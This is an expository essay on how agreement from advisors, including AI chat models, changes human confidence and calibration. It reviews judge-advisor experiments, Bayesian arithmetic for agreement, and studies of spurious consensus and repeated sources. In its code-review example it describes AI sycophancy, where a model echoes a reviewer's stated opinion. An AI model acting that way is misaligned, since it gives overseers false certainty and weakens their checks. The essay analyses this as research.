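# What AI agreement does to human confidence and to oversight

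## How confidence and advice are studied

People usually become surer of a judgment when someone else agrees with it. Psychologists have long studied this effect in experiments on advice, and it now matters wherever people check work with the help of an AI system. For example, a reviewer reads a proposed change to a company's billing software and is about 70% confident that it is sound. The reviewer pastes the change into a chat model, adds "this looks fine to me, is it sound?", and gets the reply "yes, it is sound". The reviewer is now about 90% confident and approves the change.

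The code is the same as it was a minute earlier, so the reviewer's extra 20 points of confidence are justified only to the extent that the model's "yes" is evidence. It is evidence if the model would have flagged a faulty change rather than approved anything the reviewer seemed to like. The reviewer can't tell from the reply which is true, because it would look the same either way.

### The judge-advisor experiment

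The standard laboratory version of this exchange is the judge-advisor experiment. A participant, the judge, answers a question, sees someone else's answer (the advice), and then gives a final answer, usually rating confidence both times. *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System* (Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt, 2025) reports a typical one. Students estimated the airline distance between two European capitals and rated their confidence from 1 (not at all confident) to 7 (very confident). They then saw an earlier participant's estimate of the same distance, kept or revised their own, and rated their confidence again. Each student did this twenty times, after ten practice trials without advice.

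A control group also answered every question twice but saw no advice. People may become more confident or more accurate just by thinking a question over, and researchers need such a group to separate that effect from the effect of the advice.

The judge-advisor design goes back to Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. Treffenstädt (2017), in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, explains that they saw a gap between research on group decisions, which dealt mostly with equals who settle on a joint answer, and research on individual decisions, which dealt with people on their own. A patient weighing a doctor's opinion fits neither, since one person gives a view and another decides. Sniezek and Buckley kept that division of roles but removed most of the surrounding social interaction to isolate the effect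 of the advice. In many later studies no advisor is present, and the advice consists of numbers that a computer generated or earlier participants gave.

This simple setup makes it easy to put an AI system in the advisor's place, but it also makes the experiments less like real advice-taking. In *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023) reviewed 143 articles and noted that laboratory studies usually use unsolicited advice from anonymous strangers, which plays only a minor role in real organizations. The reviewer of the billing software, by contrast, asked for the model's opinion and may consult the same model every day.

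### What advice does to answers

The best-known result is that judges give their own opinion too much weight. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice, the share of the distance towards the advice that the judge actually travels:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

A judge who starts at 0, receives advice of 100 and ends at 25 has moved 25% of the way to the advice, giving it a weight of 0.25. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) puts the typical shift at 20 to 30%. *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments* (Yaniv and Milyavsky) traces that range to a 1997 experiment by Harvey and Fischer. The average across the wider literature is higher, nearer 40%. Both figures are below 50%, which would be the sensible shift if judge and advisor were equally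 good and made their errors independently. Psychologists call this shortfall egocentric discounting.

Researchers still dispute why people favor their own answers over advice. One explanation is that judges know the reasons behind their own answer but not those behind the advice. They may also stay anchored to the first number they thought of, or overrate their own ability. To test the first explanation, Trouche and colleagues asked 99 people to estimate life expectancy in eight countries, then showed them their earlier answers next to someone else's and invited them to revise. For one country, the researchers labeled the participant's real first answer as the other person's and an arbitrary number as the participant's own. Seventy-six people did not notice, and they favored the number they took to be theirs. Any reasons they had originally had supported the other number, so merely believing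 that an opinion is one's own seems to be enough to make people favor it.

The weight people give advice also depends on how far it is from their own estimate. Yaniv and Milyavsky had students estimate the dates of historical events and then showed them two, four or eight other estimates. The students gave weight to the estimates near their own and largely ignored the distant ones. But Kämmer and colleagues cite several later experiments in which advice at a moderate distance had the most influence.

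The weight of advice is undefined when the advice equals the initial answer, because the denominator is zero. Trouche and colleagues removed sixteen such trials from their first experiment. Choice questions have a related problem. As Treffenstädt notes, researchers usually count how often the final answer matches the advice, and a judge who had already picked that answer will match it whether or not the advice had any effect. Concurring advice, meaning advice that gives the same answer as the person's initial judgment, therefore shows almost no effect on answers. Its effect appears in confidence, which most of this literature treats as a secondary outcome.

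Advice generally improves accuracy. According to Kämmer and colleagues, a single piece of advice reduces the error in numerical estimates by about 20%, and the advisor need not be an expert. Yaniv and Milyavsky cite a gain of about that size from the opinion of one randomly chosen fellow student. Averaging two people's estimates partly cancels their errors, provided the errors are independent. Advice usually raises confidence too, often along with accuracy, but Kämmer and colleagues also found studies in which judges grew more confident without becoming more accurate, and a few in which confidence fell because the advisors disagreed or were themselves unsure.

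### Confidence, accuracy and calibration

Confidence is how likely a person thinks it is that an answer is right, and accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Calibration is how closely the two match. A well-calibrated reviewer is right on 80% of the answers they give with 80% confidence. An overconfident reviewer is right less often than their confidence implies. The simplest measure of this is the overconfidence gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points.

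Suppose a reviewer judges 100 code changes with an average confidence of 80% and gets 70 right, a gap of 10 points. The reviewer then sees a model's opinion on each change and ends with an average confidence of 90% and 75 right answers. The reviewer is now more accurate but also more overconfident, because the gap has grown to 15 points. If comparable reviewers who took a second look without the model stayed at a gap of 10 points, the advice caused a calibration loss of 5 points. Neither a rise in confidence nor a rise in accuracy is therefore enough to show whether advice harmed calibration. Formal measures look beyond the gap between averages, because overconfidence on some changes can offset underconfidence on others.

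A reviewer's confidence reports can also be well calibrated but of little use. If someone reports 70% confidence on every one of the 100 changes and gets 70 right, the gap between confidence and accuracy is zero, but nobody can tell from those reports which changes need another look. Telling them apart requires metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well a person's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

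Ruscio (2000), writing about clinical prediction, summarizes a long line of work showing that people are usually more confident in their judgments than their accuracy warrants. He adds that both they and others often mistake this inflated confidence for a sign of accuracy. Similarly, Sah et al. (2013) report that confident advisors were more persuasive in early experiments, including Sniezek and Buckley's. Confidence often went with accuracy in those studies, so it was reasonable for a judge to listen to the more confident advisor.

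How an experiment asks about confidence limits what it can show. Schultze and colleagues used a seven-point scale, which can show that people became more confident but not that they were overconfident, because a rating of 6 cannot be compared with a 70% success rate. Measuring overconfidence requires expressing confidence and accuracy in the same unit, such as percentages. Yaniv and Milyavsky instead asked students for a range of years that should contain the true date with 95% probability, so the share of ranges that did contain it can be compared with 95%.

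### Agreement and sycophancy

The model may have answered "yes" to the billing change for several reasons. It may have traced the code correctly and found no fault. It may share a blind spot with the reviewer, such as a mistaken rule about rounding currency that both learned from similar tutorials. Or the words "this looks fine to me" may have influenced its answer.

Only that last case is sycophancy, a model's tendency to fit its answers to what the user believes or wants, at the expense of accuracy. One reply cannot establish a tendency, so a tester has to hold the work fixed and vary the opinion that the user expresses. If the model's verdicts change to match the opinion, the model is sycophantic. A sycophantic "yes" may happen to be correct, but the reviewer would have received the same "yes" if the code were broken.

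Mere concurrence is a much wider category, which can usefully be divided by origin. Agreement is independent when neither judgment influenced the other and the two share no sources of error. It is dependent when one judgment copies the other, was selected for matching it, or shares its errors. A sycophantic model produces dependent agreement, as does a candid model with the same blind spot as the reviewer. A reviewer also produces it by asking three models and remembering the one that concurred. Human advisors can produce dependent agreement too. *Disentangling the effects of advisor consensus and advice proximity*, by Wanzel, Schultze and Schulz-Hardt, gives the example of advisors who all consult the same database, and whose matching answers should therefore carry less information than answers from separate sources.

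### Three ways to put a person in the loop

Human-in-the-loop review requires a person to check or approve an AI system's output, or a decision made with its help. The phrase covers quite different procedures.

In the billing example, the person judges first and the AI then comments, as in a judge-advisor experiment, so there is a record of what the person thought unaided. Egocentric discounting, the tendency to give one's own opinion more weight than advice, partly protects the person from bad advice but also makes them lose some of the benefit of good advice. It matters a lot whether the model sees the person's verdict before it answers, because it can't echo an opinion it hasn't seen.

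Often, though, the AI produces the work and the person approves it. The approver may have no prior opinion, and Kämmer and colleagues report that people who have made no estimate of their own end up closer to the advice. This can make them more accurate. *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions* (Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, 2012) describes a study in which people estimated the calories in various foods with the help of other people's opinions. Participants who could not form their own estimate beforehand were less egocentric and more accurate than those who could. But they had the opinions of other people to draw on, whereas an approver commonly has a single draft from a single system. The approver also cannot recover an unaided view afterwards. Kämmer and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who had already seen an advisor's estimate were told to form an independent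 opinion. They moved away from the advice and ended up further from it than people who had formed their opinion before seeing it.

A third possibility is that several AIs agree before the person decides, as when one model writes the code, two others approve it, and a human receives it with three approvals attached. Judges generally take agreement among advisors as a sign of accuracy, and in several experiments that Kämmer and colleagues reviewed, they gave more weight to estimates that were close together. But three approvals from copies of one model may be little better as evidence than a single approval.

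### Three views of the surer reviewer

There are three views of the reviewer who signs at 90%. The first is that agreement should raise confidence. *Psychology of advisor choice* explains that accurate people who judge independently agree more often than inaccurate ones, so a match is evidence of being right. The second is that people trust agreement too much. Matching answers make them surer even when the match is weak evidence, perhaps because, as Wanzel and colleagues suggest, people strive for consistency. The third is that sycophantic models create false certainty by repeating the user's own opinion as if it were a second opinion.

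A person could hold all three views at once, about different reviewers and different models. The views differ on questions of fact. The first is whether agreement from an ordinary AI system, one with no special tendency to flatter, raises a person's confidence more than their accuracy. The second is whether reviewers who become more confident then check less, and how many errors they miss as a result. Both answers depend on how one measures the calibration loss. If the loss is real, a third question is whether a change in procedure, such as hiding the reviewer's verdict from the model, can reduce it without losing the benefit of good advice.

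## The case that agreement should raise confidence

The reviewer of the billing change went from 70% to 90% confident after one short reply. That increase can be exactly right, and a little arithmetic shows when.

Take a question with two possible answers, such as whether a code change is sound or faulty. The person answers such questions correctly with probability a, the advisor with probability b, and neither one's chance of being right depends on whether the other is right. Both are then right with probability ab and both wrong with probability (1 − a)(1 − b). Since there is only one wrong answer to give, two people who are both wrong also agree. Agreement arises in no other way, so

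chance of being right given agreement = ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

Suppose two people each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. Over 100 questions, they will typically both be right on 49, both be wrong on 9 and disagree on 42. They are therefore right on 49 of the 58 questions where they agree, or about 84%. Someone who was 70% sure of an answer should become about 84% sure on learning that the other person agrees, even without looking at the question again.

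On the 42 questions where the person and the AI disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so the person's confidence should drop to 50%. Their average confidence over all 100 questions is still 70%. The advice has not made the person more accurate, but it has separated 58 fairly safe answers from 42 that have a 50% chance of being right, which is a gain in metacognitive sensitivity. The gain depends on confidence falling after disagreement as well as rising after agreement. A person who goes up to 84% after agreement but stays at 70% after disagreement will average 78% confidence on answers that are right 70% of the time, even though every rise was the correct size.

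The formula is easier to use with odds. A confidence of 70% is odds of 7 to 3, and agreement from an advisor who is right 80% of the time multiplies those odds by 4, giving 28 to 3, or about 90%. So the billing reviewer's jump was the right size if the model judges code independently and is right 80% of the time on sound and faulty changes alike. More precisely, the multiplier is how many times more often the model approves a sound change than a faulty one. Many models will approve nearly all sound changes, so the multiplier depends mostly on how often they approve faulty ones. If a model approves 96% of sound changes but also 80% of faulty ones, its approval justifies raising confidence from 70% to only about 74%. Such a model could still score high on accuracy in a codebase where most changes are sound.

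Philosophers have defended the same arithmetic as a rule for everyday reasoning. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, propose it for someone who learns how confident a peer is, with the two people's confidence levels in place of a and b. In an example taken from the philosopher Christensen, a doctor who is 97% confident in a drug dosage asks an equally qualified colleague to work it out separately. The colleague arrives at the same dosage with 96% confidence. Averaging the two figures would make the doctor slightly less confident, which seems wrong. The formula gives 99.9%. By the same formula, two spectators who are each 80% sure that the same horse won should both move to 94% when they learn each other's confidence.

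Two people who learn each other's opinions can both end up surer than either was at the start, a result that Easwaran and colleagues call synergy. This can be reasonable because each opinion stands in for evidence the other person lacks. According to *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024), when the opinions concern objective chances, the rule in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own. The rule breaks down when two people rely on the same evidence, because they would count it twice. Easwaran and colleagues intend the basic rule for people whose evidence is completely independent, and suggest a modified version for peers who share background knowledge.

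Agreement can be stronger evidence when a question has more than two possible answers. With ten possible answers and errors spread evenly over the nine wrong ones, two independent people who are each right 70% of the time will give the same wrong answer on only 1% of questions, so their shared answers are right 98% of the time. Agreement among more people also raises the chance of being right. On a two-option question, it goes from 84% to 93% if a third independent person with 70% accuracy agrees.

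The idea that agreement should raise confidence underlies Condorcet's 1785 theorem about majority votes, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes as the first and simplest jury theorem. It assumes that voters are competent and independent, and concludes that very large crowds are infallible. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) object that real voters "notoriously" violate the independence assumption, and that this assumption leads to the theorem's implausible conclusion. From weaker assumptions, they prove that large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups.

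### Copying and shared errors

To see how much depends on independence, suppose that the advisor copies the person's answer with probability s and otherwise judges independently with accuracy b. When the person is right, the advisor agrees either by copying or by getting the answer right. When the person is wrong, the advisor agrees either by copying or by making the same mistake. Therefore

chance of being right given agreement = a[s + (1 − s)b] / (a[s + (1 − s)b] + (1 − a)[s + (1 − s)(1 − b)])

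With a = 0.7 and b = 0.8, as in the billing example, the results are:

| Probability of copying (s) | How often the advisor agrees | Person right, given agreement | Person right, given disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 78% | 37% |
| 1 | 100% | 70% | never happens |

As copying increases, agreement becomes more common and less informative, until at full copying (s = 1) it carries no information. A person who mistakenly treated the half-copying advisor as independent would be 90% confident on the agreed questions but right on only 78% of them.

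The advisor's track record would not reveal the copying. An advisor who copies half the time is right 75% of the time overall, since the copied answers are right 70% of the time and the others 80%. Agreement from an independent advisor with the same 75% record would justify 88% confidence, ten points more than agreement from the advisor who copies. Disagreement is equally informative however often the advisor copies, because an advisor who disagrees cannot have copied. A "no" from a model that usually defers to its user therefore deserves as much attention as a "no" from one that never does, provided the two are equally accurate when they judge independently.

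Shared errors have a similar effect without any copying. Let c be the amount by which the chance that both are right exceeds ab. The chance that both are wrong then exceeds (1 − a)(1 − b) by the same amount, and

chance of being right given agreement = (ab + c) / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) + 2c)

For two people with 70% accuracy, this falls from 84% when c is zero to 70% when they always succeed and fail together.

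Questions that mislead most people are one source of such errors. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) had people judge on their own which of two irregular lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger, and deliberately included many comparisons that most people get wrong. Participants were right on only about a quarter of those, and were more confident when they gave the popular wrong answer than when they gave the correct one. Koriat then paired participants in the analysis and took the more confident one's answer. On the misleading comparisons, this answer was right just 20% of the time, worse than either participant alone, although on the comparisons that most people got right it beat the better participant by 86% to 82%. Misleading general knowledge questions have the same effect. When two people disagree about whether Canberra or Sydney is the capital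 of Australia, the more confident one is more likely to be wrong.

Suppose a fifth of all questions are misleading in this way, and two people who never communicate each get 25% of those right and about 81% of the rest. Each is still right 70% of the time overall. When they agree, they are now right 79% of the time, a modest drop from 84%. But when they agree on a misleading question, they are right only 10% of the time, and they can't tell from their agreement which questions are misleading.

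### What people bet after agreeing

The formula gives the confidence people should have, which may be far from the confidence they do have. Pescetelli, Rees and Bahrami (2016), in *The Perceptual and Social Components of Metacognition*, tested this with 32 men in 16 pairs, using bets to measure confidence. Each man saw two brief displays of striped patches and had to say which display contained a patch with stronger contrast. Software adjusted the difficulty to keep everyone right about 71% of the time. Each man privately bet between 20 pence and £1 on his own answer. The pair then saw both answers and bets, talked, and placed a joint bet on a joint answer. A wrong answer lost the stake, and the researchers paid out half the earnings from a few randomly chosen trials.

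Joint bets were 1.29 standard deviations higher than private bets after agreement, a large effect, and 0.38 lower after disagreement. Accuracy also rose more after agreement than it fell after disagreement. Pairs with a bigger gap between these two effects in their bets tended to have a bigger gap in accuracy too, but with so few pairs the correlation (0.34) was only borderline significant.

The pattern is consistent with the arithmetic, in which a person with 70% accuracy gains 14 points from agreement and loses 20 from disagreement. Those figures assume that the person keeps their own answer, and the men's private answers did show the larger change after disagreement. Their joint answers did better because the pairs tended to settle disagreements in favor of whoever had bet more, and that person was right more often than not. Disagreement therefore lowered their accuracy less than it would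 have if they had settled it by coin toss, so the modest fall in their bets was appropriate.

This is the best direct evidence that people can give agreement roughly the weight it deserves, but the conditions were favorable. On 156 of the 256 trials, the pairs found out immediately whether they had been right, so they could learn how reliable their agreement was. Code reviewers seldom get such prompt feedback. The pairs' joint bets also differ from one person's private confidence, since people may be bolder when they share responsibility.

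The remaining trials give less support to the view that people weigh agreement well. On 50 of them, neither display contained a target. The men agreed about half the time, as they would by chance, so their agreement was uninformative. Yet it raised their bets about as much as it did on ordinary trials. This was reasonable, because they could not know that these trials were blank. On another 50 trials, the software showed the two men targets in different displays, so whenever they agreed, one of them was wrong. Joint bets after agreement were somewhat lower on these trials than on ordinary ones. Pescetelli and colleagues suggest that the mistaken partner was probably less sure and had bet less. The pairs seem to have judged well how informative agreement was on average, but to have recognized misleading agreement only to the extent that one partner already had doubts.

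### Judging an advisor without knowing the answers

Using the formula requires an estimate of the advisor's accuracy. People often have no record to consult and never learn the right answers, so they may have to estimate accuracy from how often the advisor agrees with them. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, argue that this can be done sensibly. If a person is right with probability a and an independent advisor with probability b, the two agree on a share ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) of two-option questions. When the person is right 70% of the time, an advisor who is right 80% of the time will agree on 62% of questions, and one who is right 60% of the time will agree on 54%. The rate of agreement is therefore a clue to the advisor's accuracy.

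Agreement is a faint clue to an advisor's accuracy, because a 20-point difference in accuracy between two advisors becomes only an 8-point difference in how often they agree with the person. In general, the difference in accuracy is multiplied by 2a − 1, where a is the person's own accuracy. It disappears when the person is guessing and is almost fully preserved when the person is nearly certain. On questions the person gets right 95% of the time, the same two advisors would agree with the person 77% and 59% of the time, a difference of 18 points. It therefore makes sense to judge an advisor mostly on the questions one is sure about. Pescetelli and Yeung call this the agreement-in-confidence heuristic. People trust an advisor more after agreement and less after disagreement, and they adjust their trust by more when they were confident in their own answer.

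Their first experiment used the judge-advisor design to test whether people can learn about advisors without feedback. Forty-six participants judged which of two boxes contained more dots, with advice from four computer-generated advisors. Two advisors were right 80% of the time and two were right 60% of the time. In each pair, one advisor was always right when it said "I'm sure", while the other sounded sure or unsure regardless of whether its advice was correct. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong. The other half got only their overall score at the end of each block, which could not help them tell the advisors apart.

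Across all 46 participants, advisors who were more accurate or whose expressions of certainty were informative got higher competence ratings and had more influence on final confidence. Among the 23 participants without feedback, the better advisors still reliably had more influence. Their ratings leaned the same way but fell short of statistical significance (p = .07 for the advisor's accuracy and p = .05 for how informative the advisor's certainty was). Pescetelli and Yeung found no significant difference between the groups with and without feedback, but with 23 people in each, the experiment could easily have missed one. The weak ratings are unsurprising, because participants saw each advisor's judgment 100 times, and an accurate advisor would have agreed with them only about eight times more than an inaccurate one. The advisors in this experiment judged independently of the participants,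 an assumption that the second and third experiments dropped.

Agreement is much stronger evidence of accuracy when there are more people to compare. *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups* (Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues, 2019) proves that people who agree more often with the rest of a group can be expected to be more accurate, as long as the others are right more than half the time on average. The paper also tests this on records where the correct answers were known. The correlation between agreeing with others and being right was 0.56 for 101 radiologists reading mammograms, 0.83 for dermatologists diagnosing skin lesions, and 0.84 both for forecasters of political events and for people judging which of two cities was larger. Good performers' judgments were more alike than those of poor performers, who made many different errors.

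In simulations, the relationship usually held even when people's decisions were correlated, but it failed on cases where most of the group was wrong, such as Koriat's misleading lines and shapes. Giving more weight to confident answers would not help there, because on such questions people tend to be more confident when they are wrong.

Even someone who knows nothing about the subject or the sources can learn something from the sources' agreement. Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier (2025), in *How wise is the crowd*, simulated groups of independent, unbiased people whose competence varied. Answers that were closer together were more accurate under every distribution of competence they tried. The people who gave them were also more competent on average, but the link with competence ranged from very strong to very weak, since an incompetent person can guess the right answer by luck.

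Six experiments with 1,197 people in the UK showed that they draw both conclusions. In one, participants saw three players choose among three options in an unspecified game and estimated the chance that one of the players was right. Their estimates rose by about 17 percentage points with each step up in agreement, from a player outvoted by the other two to a player both others agreed with, which was less than the simulations warranted. Participants also did not give agreement more weight when there were ten options instead of three, although players are then much less likely to make the same mistake by chance.

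Participants were less consistent in considering where the agreement came from. When three experts gave similar forecasts of a stock's price, participants rated the forecasts 1.9 points more accurate on a seven-point scale than forecasts that were far apart. The difference shrank to 0.9 points when all three experts owned the stock and stood to gain if others believed the forecast. Participants gave this agreement less weight, but they still treated it as a sign of accuracy even though the experts' shared interest was enough to explain it. Participants' confidence rose slightly when they were told that players had talked at length before giving their estimates. Pfänder and colleagues say this may be reasonable, since discussion improves a group's answers in many tasks.

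## The case that people trust agreement too much

When three experts with a shared financial interest agreed about a stock, people discounted their agreement but still gave it some weight. Several psychologists think people typically respond to the agreement itself and largely neglect where it came from.

By the formula for independent judges, confidence should rise after agreement, so a rise alone doesn't show that people trust agreement too much. Unchanged accuracy is also weak evidence, since someone who hears "I agree" has no reason to change their answer. A better test compares agreement that is good evidence with agreement that is poor evidence, and lets participants know which they are getting. Participants who become just as confident either way are reasoning badly, but if they had no way of knowing how good the evidence was, they may be reasoning well and still end up overconfident.

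### Opinions chosen because they match

Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009), in *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, ran a test close to this one. Participants estimated the calories in portions of food, such as a cup of yogurt, and rated their confidence. They then saw three other people's estimates, could revise their own, rated their confidence again and could bet on their accuracy. On half the trials, the researchers drew the three estimates at random from a pool of 100 from earlier participants. On the other half, they picked them from the estimates closest to the participant's own.

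Participants knew whether they were seeing random opinions or ones chosen to match their own. On half the trials, a header on the screen described the estimates as "selected from those closest to your own initial opinion", according to the Overcoming Bias blog post *Echo Chamber Confidence*. Even so, confidence rose only on those trials. Participants also bet more often on estimates they had made after seeing matching opinions (58%) than random ones (42%), yet their final estimates were more accurate with the random opinions. In a conference abstract about the same work, Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2008) call it paradoxical that people were surer of their less accurate estimates even though they knew how the opinions had been chosen.

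Someone who guesses 300 calories for a food that has 150 will usually find three people in a hundred who also guessed about 300, so their agreement is weak evidence that the guess is right. It still has some value, because if even the three nearest estimates are far away, the person is an outlier and has reason to doubt the guess. Randomly chosen estimates are less reassuring because they conflict with one another, but they can move a bad guess closer to the truth. Yaniv and colleagues conclude that people underrate independent opinions that conflict and put some trust in agreement that results from how the opinions were selected.

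This is the clearest evidence of an error in reasoning, because participants had the information they needed and became more confident anyway. But as a commenter on the Overcoming Bias post noted, the quoted passages don't make clear whether the header or the opinions themselves made the difference. The two changed together, so participants may have discounted the matching opinions, but not enough. Researchers could measure how much the header mattered by showing people equally close estimates that really were random.

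The psychologist Hugo Mercier has suggested that people who give several opinions little more weight than one may be guarding against the possibility that the opinions all share a source. In the online discussion of *Exploiting the wisdom of others*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel replied that in the calorie results people gave more influence to correlated opinions, the opposite of what such caution would produce. They added that participants had no reason to suspect the advisors of conspiring. In their own later experiments, too, confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Participants who could not form an estimate before seeing advice used the advice better, but in all three studies they were less confident than participants who had an estimate of their own.

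### One source, repeated

Agreement also loses value when several people repeat the same source. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) reports five online experiments, with 240 participants each, that tested whether people notice this. In the first, participants read invented news articles about Japan's economy and rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they agreed that it would keep improving. One group read four positive articles, each citing a different expert, and one negative article. Another group read the same articles, except that the four positive ones all cited one expert. A comparison group read one positive and one negative article.

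The four separate experts raised agreement by 15 points over the comparison group, and the single expert cited four times raised it by 13. Participants picked out the cited experts from a list at a rate well above chance, and the effect persisted among those who identified every source correctly, so they had not simply overlooked the repetition.

The later experiments tested possible explanations. Journalists might check an expert's credentials before citing them, so the second experiment used student essays about a Swedish tax policy, and all the positive essays gave the same six facts. The third returned to the Japanese economy, but participants had to identify the sources before giving their rating. In the fourth, participants first answered whether articles that cite different sources are more believable than articles that all cite the same one. Half said yes, a third saw no difference,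 and 16% found articles citing the same source more believable. The fifth used students' claims that they had, or had not, seen a bear on a school campus.

| Experiment | Gain from four separate sources | Gain from one source repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's economy | 15 points | 13 points |
| Swedish tax policy | 12 | 11 |
| Japan's economy, sources identified first | 14 | 11 |
| Japan's economy, only people who had called separate sources more believable | 20 | 14 |
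| Bear on campus | 23 | 4 |

The first three experiments found no statistically significant difference between separate and repeated sources, but with 80 people in each group, a single experiment could easily miss a discount of several points for repetition. Roughly pooling the three gives a discount of about 2 points, and probably no more than 6, out of a gain of about 14, so people kept most of the extra confidence. The fourth experiment doesn't clearly support Yousif and colleagues' conclusion that people are persuaded by repetition even after rejecting it in principle. Its 6-point gap was the largest of the four experiments on economic questions, and the comparison included only 79 people, so they may well have discounted the repeated source to some extent.

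Participants also showed some sign of discounting when they had to identify the sources first. After the researchers removed the highest and lowest fifth of ratings in each group, people who had read the repeated source were less confident than those who had read separate sources, though still more confident than the comparison group. A preregistered repeat of the experiment gave the same result.

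It is harder to tell here than in the calorie experiment whether people made an error. Yousif and colleagues acknowledge that participants might have reasoned that four students all chose the same source because it was the most persuasive. That would justify some extra confidence, though hardly as much as if four experts had reached the same conclusion separately. The experiments also can't show overconfidence, because the questions about the economy and the tax had no right answers to score people against.

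The bear experiment limits the claim further. When only one student had seen the bear, four articles repeating that student's account added 4 points, a gain that was not significant. People evidently understand that repeating an eyewitness's account adds no evidence, but they don't apply the same principle to expert opinion. Yousif and colleagues suggest the illusion is strongest for claims that nobody can check by looking.

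### Advisors who agree too often

People who consult the same advisors repeatedly also have to learn whom to trust. Pescetelli and Yeung showed in their first experiment that people can do this to some extent without feedback when the advisors judge independently. The second experiment removed that independence. Another 46 people did the same task with boxes of dots, but software decided how often each of four advisors would agree with them, depending on whether their first answer was right or wrong. Two advisors were right about 80% of the time and two about 60%. Within each pair, one agreed with the participant on about 80% of trials and the other on about 60%, so the less accurate advisor who agreed often was like a colleague who tends to make the same mistakes as the participant.

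The settings make it possible to work out how much each advisor's verdict was worth. For a participant who is right 70% of the time, as the researchers intended, the figures are:

| Advisor's accuracy | How often the advisor agrees | Person right, given agreement | Person right, given disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 81% | 25% |
| 80% | 60% | 92% | 38% |
| 60% | 80% | 69% | 75% |
| 60% | 60% | 75% | 63% |

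Agreement from the less accurate advisor who usually agreed was no evidence that the participant was right, since it left the chance of that one percentage point below the original 70%. Disagreement from this advisor should have made participants slightly more confident, because it came mostly when they were right. Between two equally accurate advisors, agreement was stronger evidence when it came from the one who agreed less often.

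The 23 participants without feedback rated advisors who agreed with them more often as more competent, and did not reliably distinguish accurate advisors from inaccurate ones. Accuracy had a small effect on how far the advice moved their confidence (p = .05), but agreement had a larger one. Advisors who often disagreed had less influence even when they agreed, although their agreement was more informative. The other 23 participants, who had feedback, gave accuracy the most weight, but they also rated advisors who agreed more often higher and were more influenced by them.

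Without feedback, participants had no direct way to tell an accurate advisor from one who shared their mistakes. Relying on agreement was sensible, and it failed because the researchers had designed the advisors so that agreement didn't indicate accuracy. The results from participants with feedback are better evidence of an error, since those participants could have learned that the more agreeable advisors were no more accurate. But they would have had to track four advisors over hundreds of trials, and the preference for agreement was modest (p = .02 for both ratings and influence).

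In Pescetelli and Yeung's third experiment, all three advisors were right 70% of the time and agreed with the participant on 58% of trials, but they differed in when they agreed. When the participant had the right answer, a "bias-sharing" advisor agreed 80% of the time if the participant was confident and 60% if the participant was unsure. An "anti-bias" advisor did the reverse, and an unbiased one agreed 70% of the time regardless of confidence.

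The 23 participants without feedback rated the bias-sharing advisor most competent, clearly above the unbiased advisor but not reliably above the anti-bias one. The 25 with feedback rated the anti-bias advisor highest and the bias-sharing advisor lowest. Their preference makes sense, because support is more useful to people when they are unsure than when they are already confident. Participants without feedback seem to have judged advisors by whether they backed confident answers, as the agreement-in-confidence heuristic predicts, but the heuristic does not explain why they rated the unbiased advisor lowest.

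Trusting those who agree with you can also divide a population. Pescetelli and Yeung simulated agents with different biases that learned whom to trust from agreement, weighted by confidence. Agents with the same bias came to trust one another and distrust the rest, but only when no agent received feedback on who was right.

In a 2024 follow-up, *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, Jaquiery and Yeung tested whether people also seek out advisors who agree with them. They analyzed 360 people across nine experiments, some using the dots task and others asking whether a historical event happened before or after a given date. Participants first got to know two advisors, then chose between them on each trial. Without feedback, they tended to choose the advisor who agreed with them more. When one advisor was more accurate and the other more agreeable, people with feedback overwhelmingly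 chose the accurate one, while the choices of people without feedback varied widely. This suggests that many people use agreement to judge accuracy only when they lack better evidence.

### Talking it over

Conversation can raise confidence whether or not the other person agrees. *Interaction with others increases decision confidence* (Heath and Gonzalez, 1995) reports three studies of people who discussed a decision with others and then made it alone. In predictions about sports, discussion made people more confident but did not improve their accuracy, calibration or metacognitive sensitivity. In dilemmas about taking risks, people barely responded to opposition. Even those who faced unanimous disagreement often neither changed their choice nor lowered their confidence.

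Average confidence in the sports predictions rose but accuracy did not change, so the rise was not justified. But agreement may not have been the cause. Heath and Gonzalez attribute the rise to "rationale construction", in which having to explain a choice to others makes people surer of it. In the third study, people who built a case for their position without any discussion also became more confident, though Heath and Gonzalez call this a preliminary test. If they are right, part of the confidence that people gain in conversation comes from making their own case, and they would gain it even without a listener.

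Working with a partner may also make people less open to outside advice. In *The Cost of Collaboration*, Minson and Mueller (2012) compared individuals with pairs who discussed each question and gave a joint estimate. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Two Heads Are Not Always Better Than One*, a news release about the study, 252 people estimated nine quantities about US geography, demographics and commerce. They then saw other people's estimates and could revise their own. They started each round with a $30 bonus and lost $1 per percentage point of error.

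Pairs were more confident than individuals and gave outside estimates less weight. Their initial estimates were slightly more accurate, but that advantage disappeared after everyone had revised. Minson and Mueller calculated that pairs would have been significantly more accurate if they had used the outside estimates as much as individuals did.

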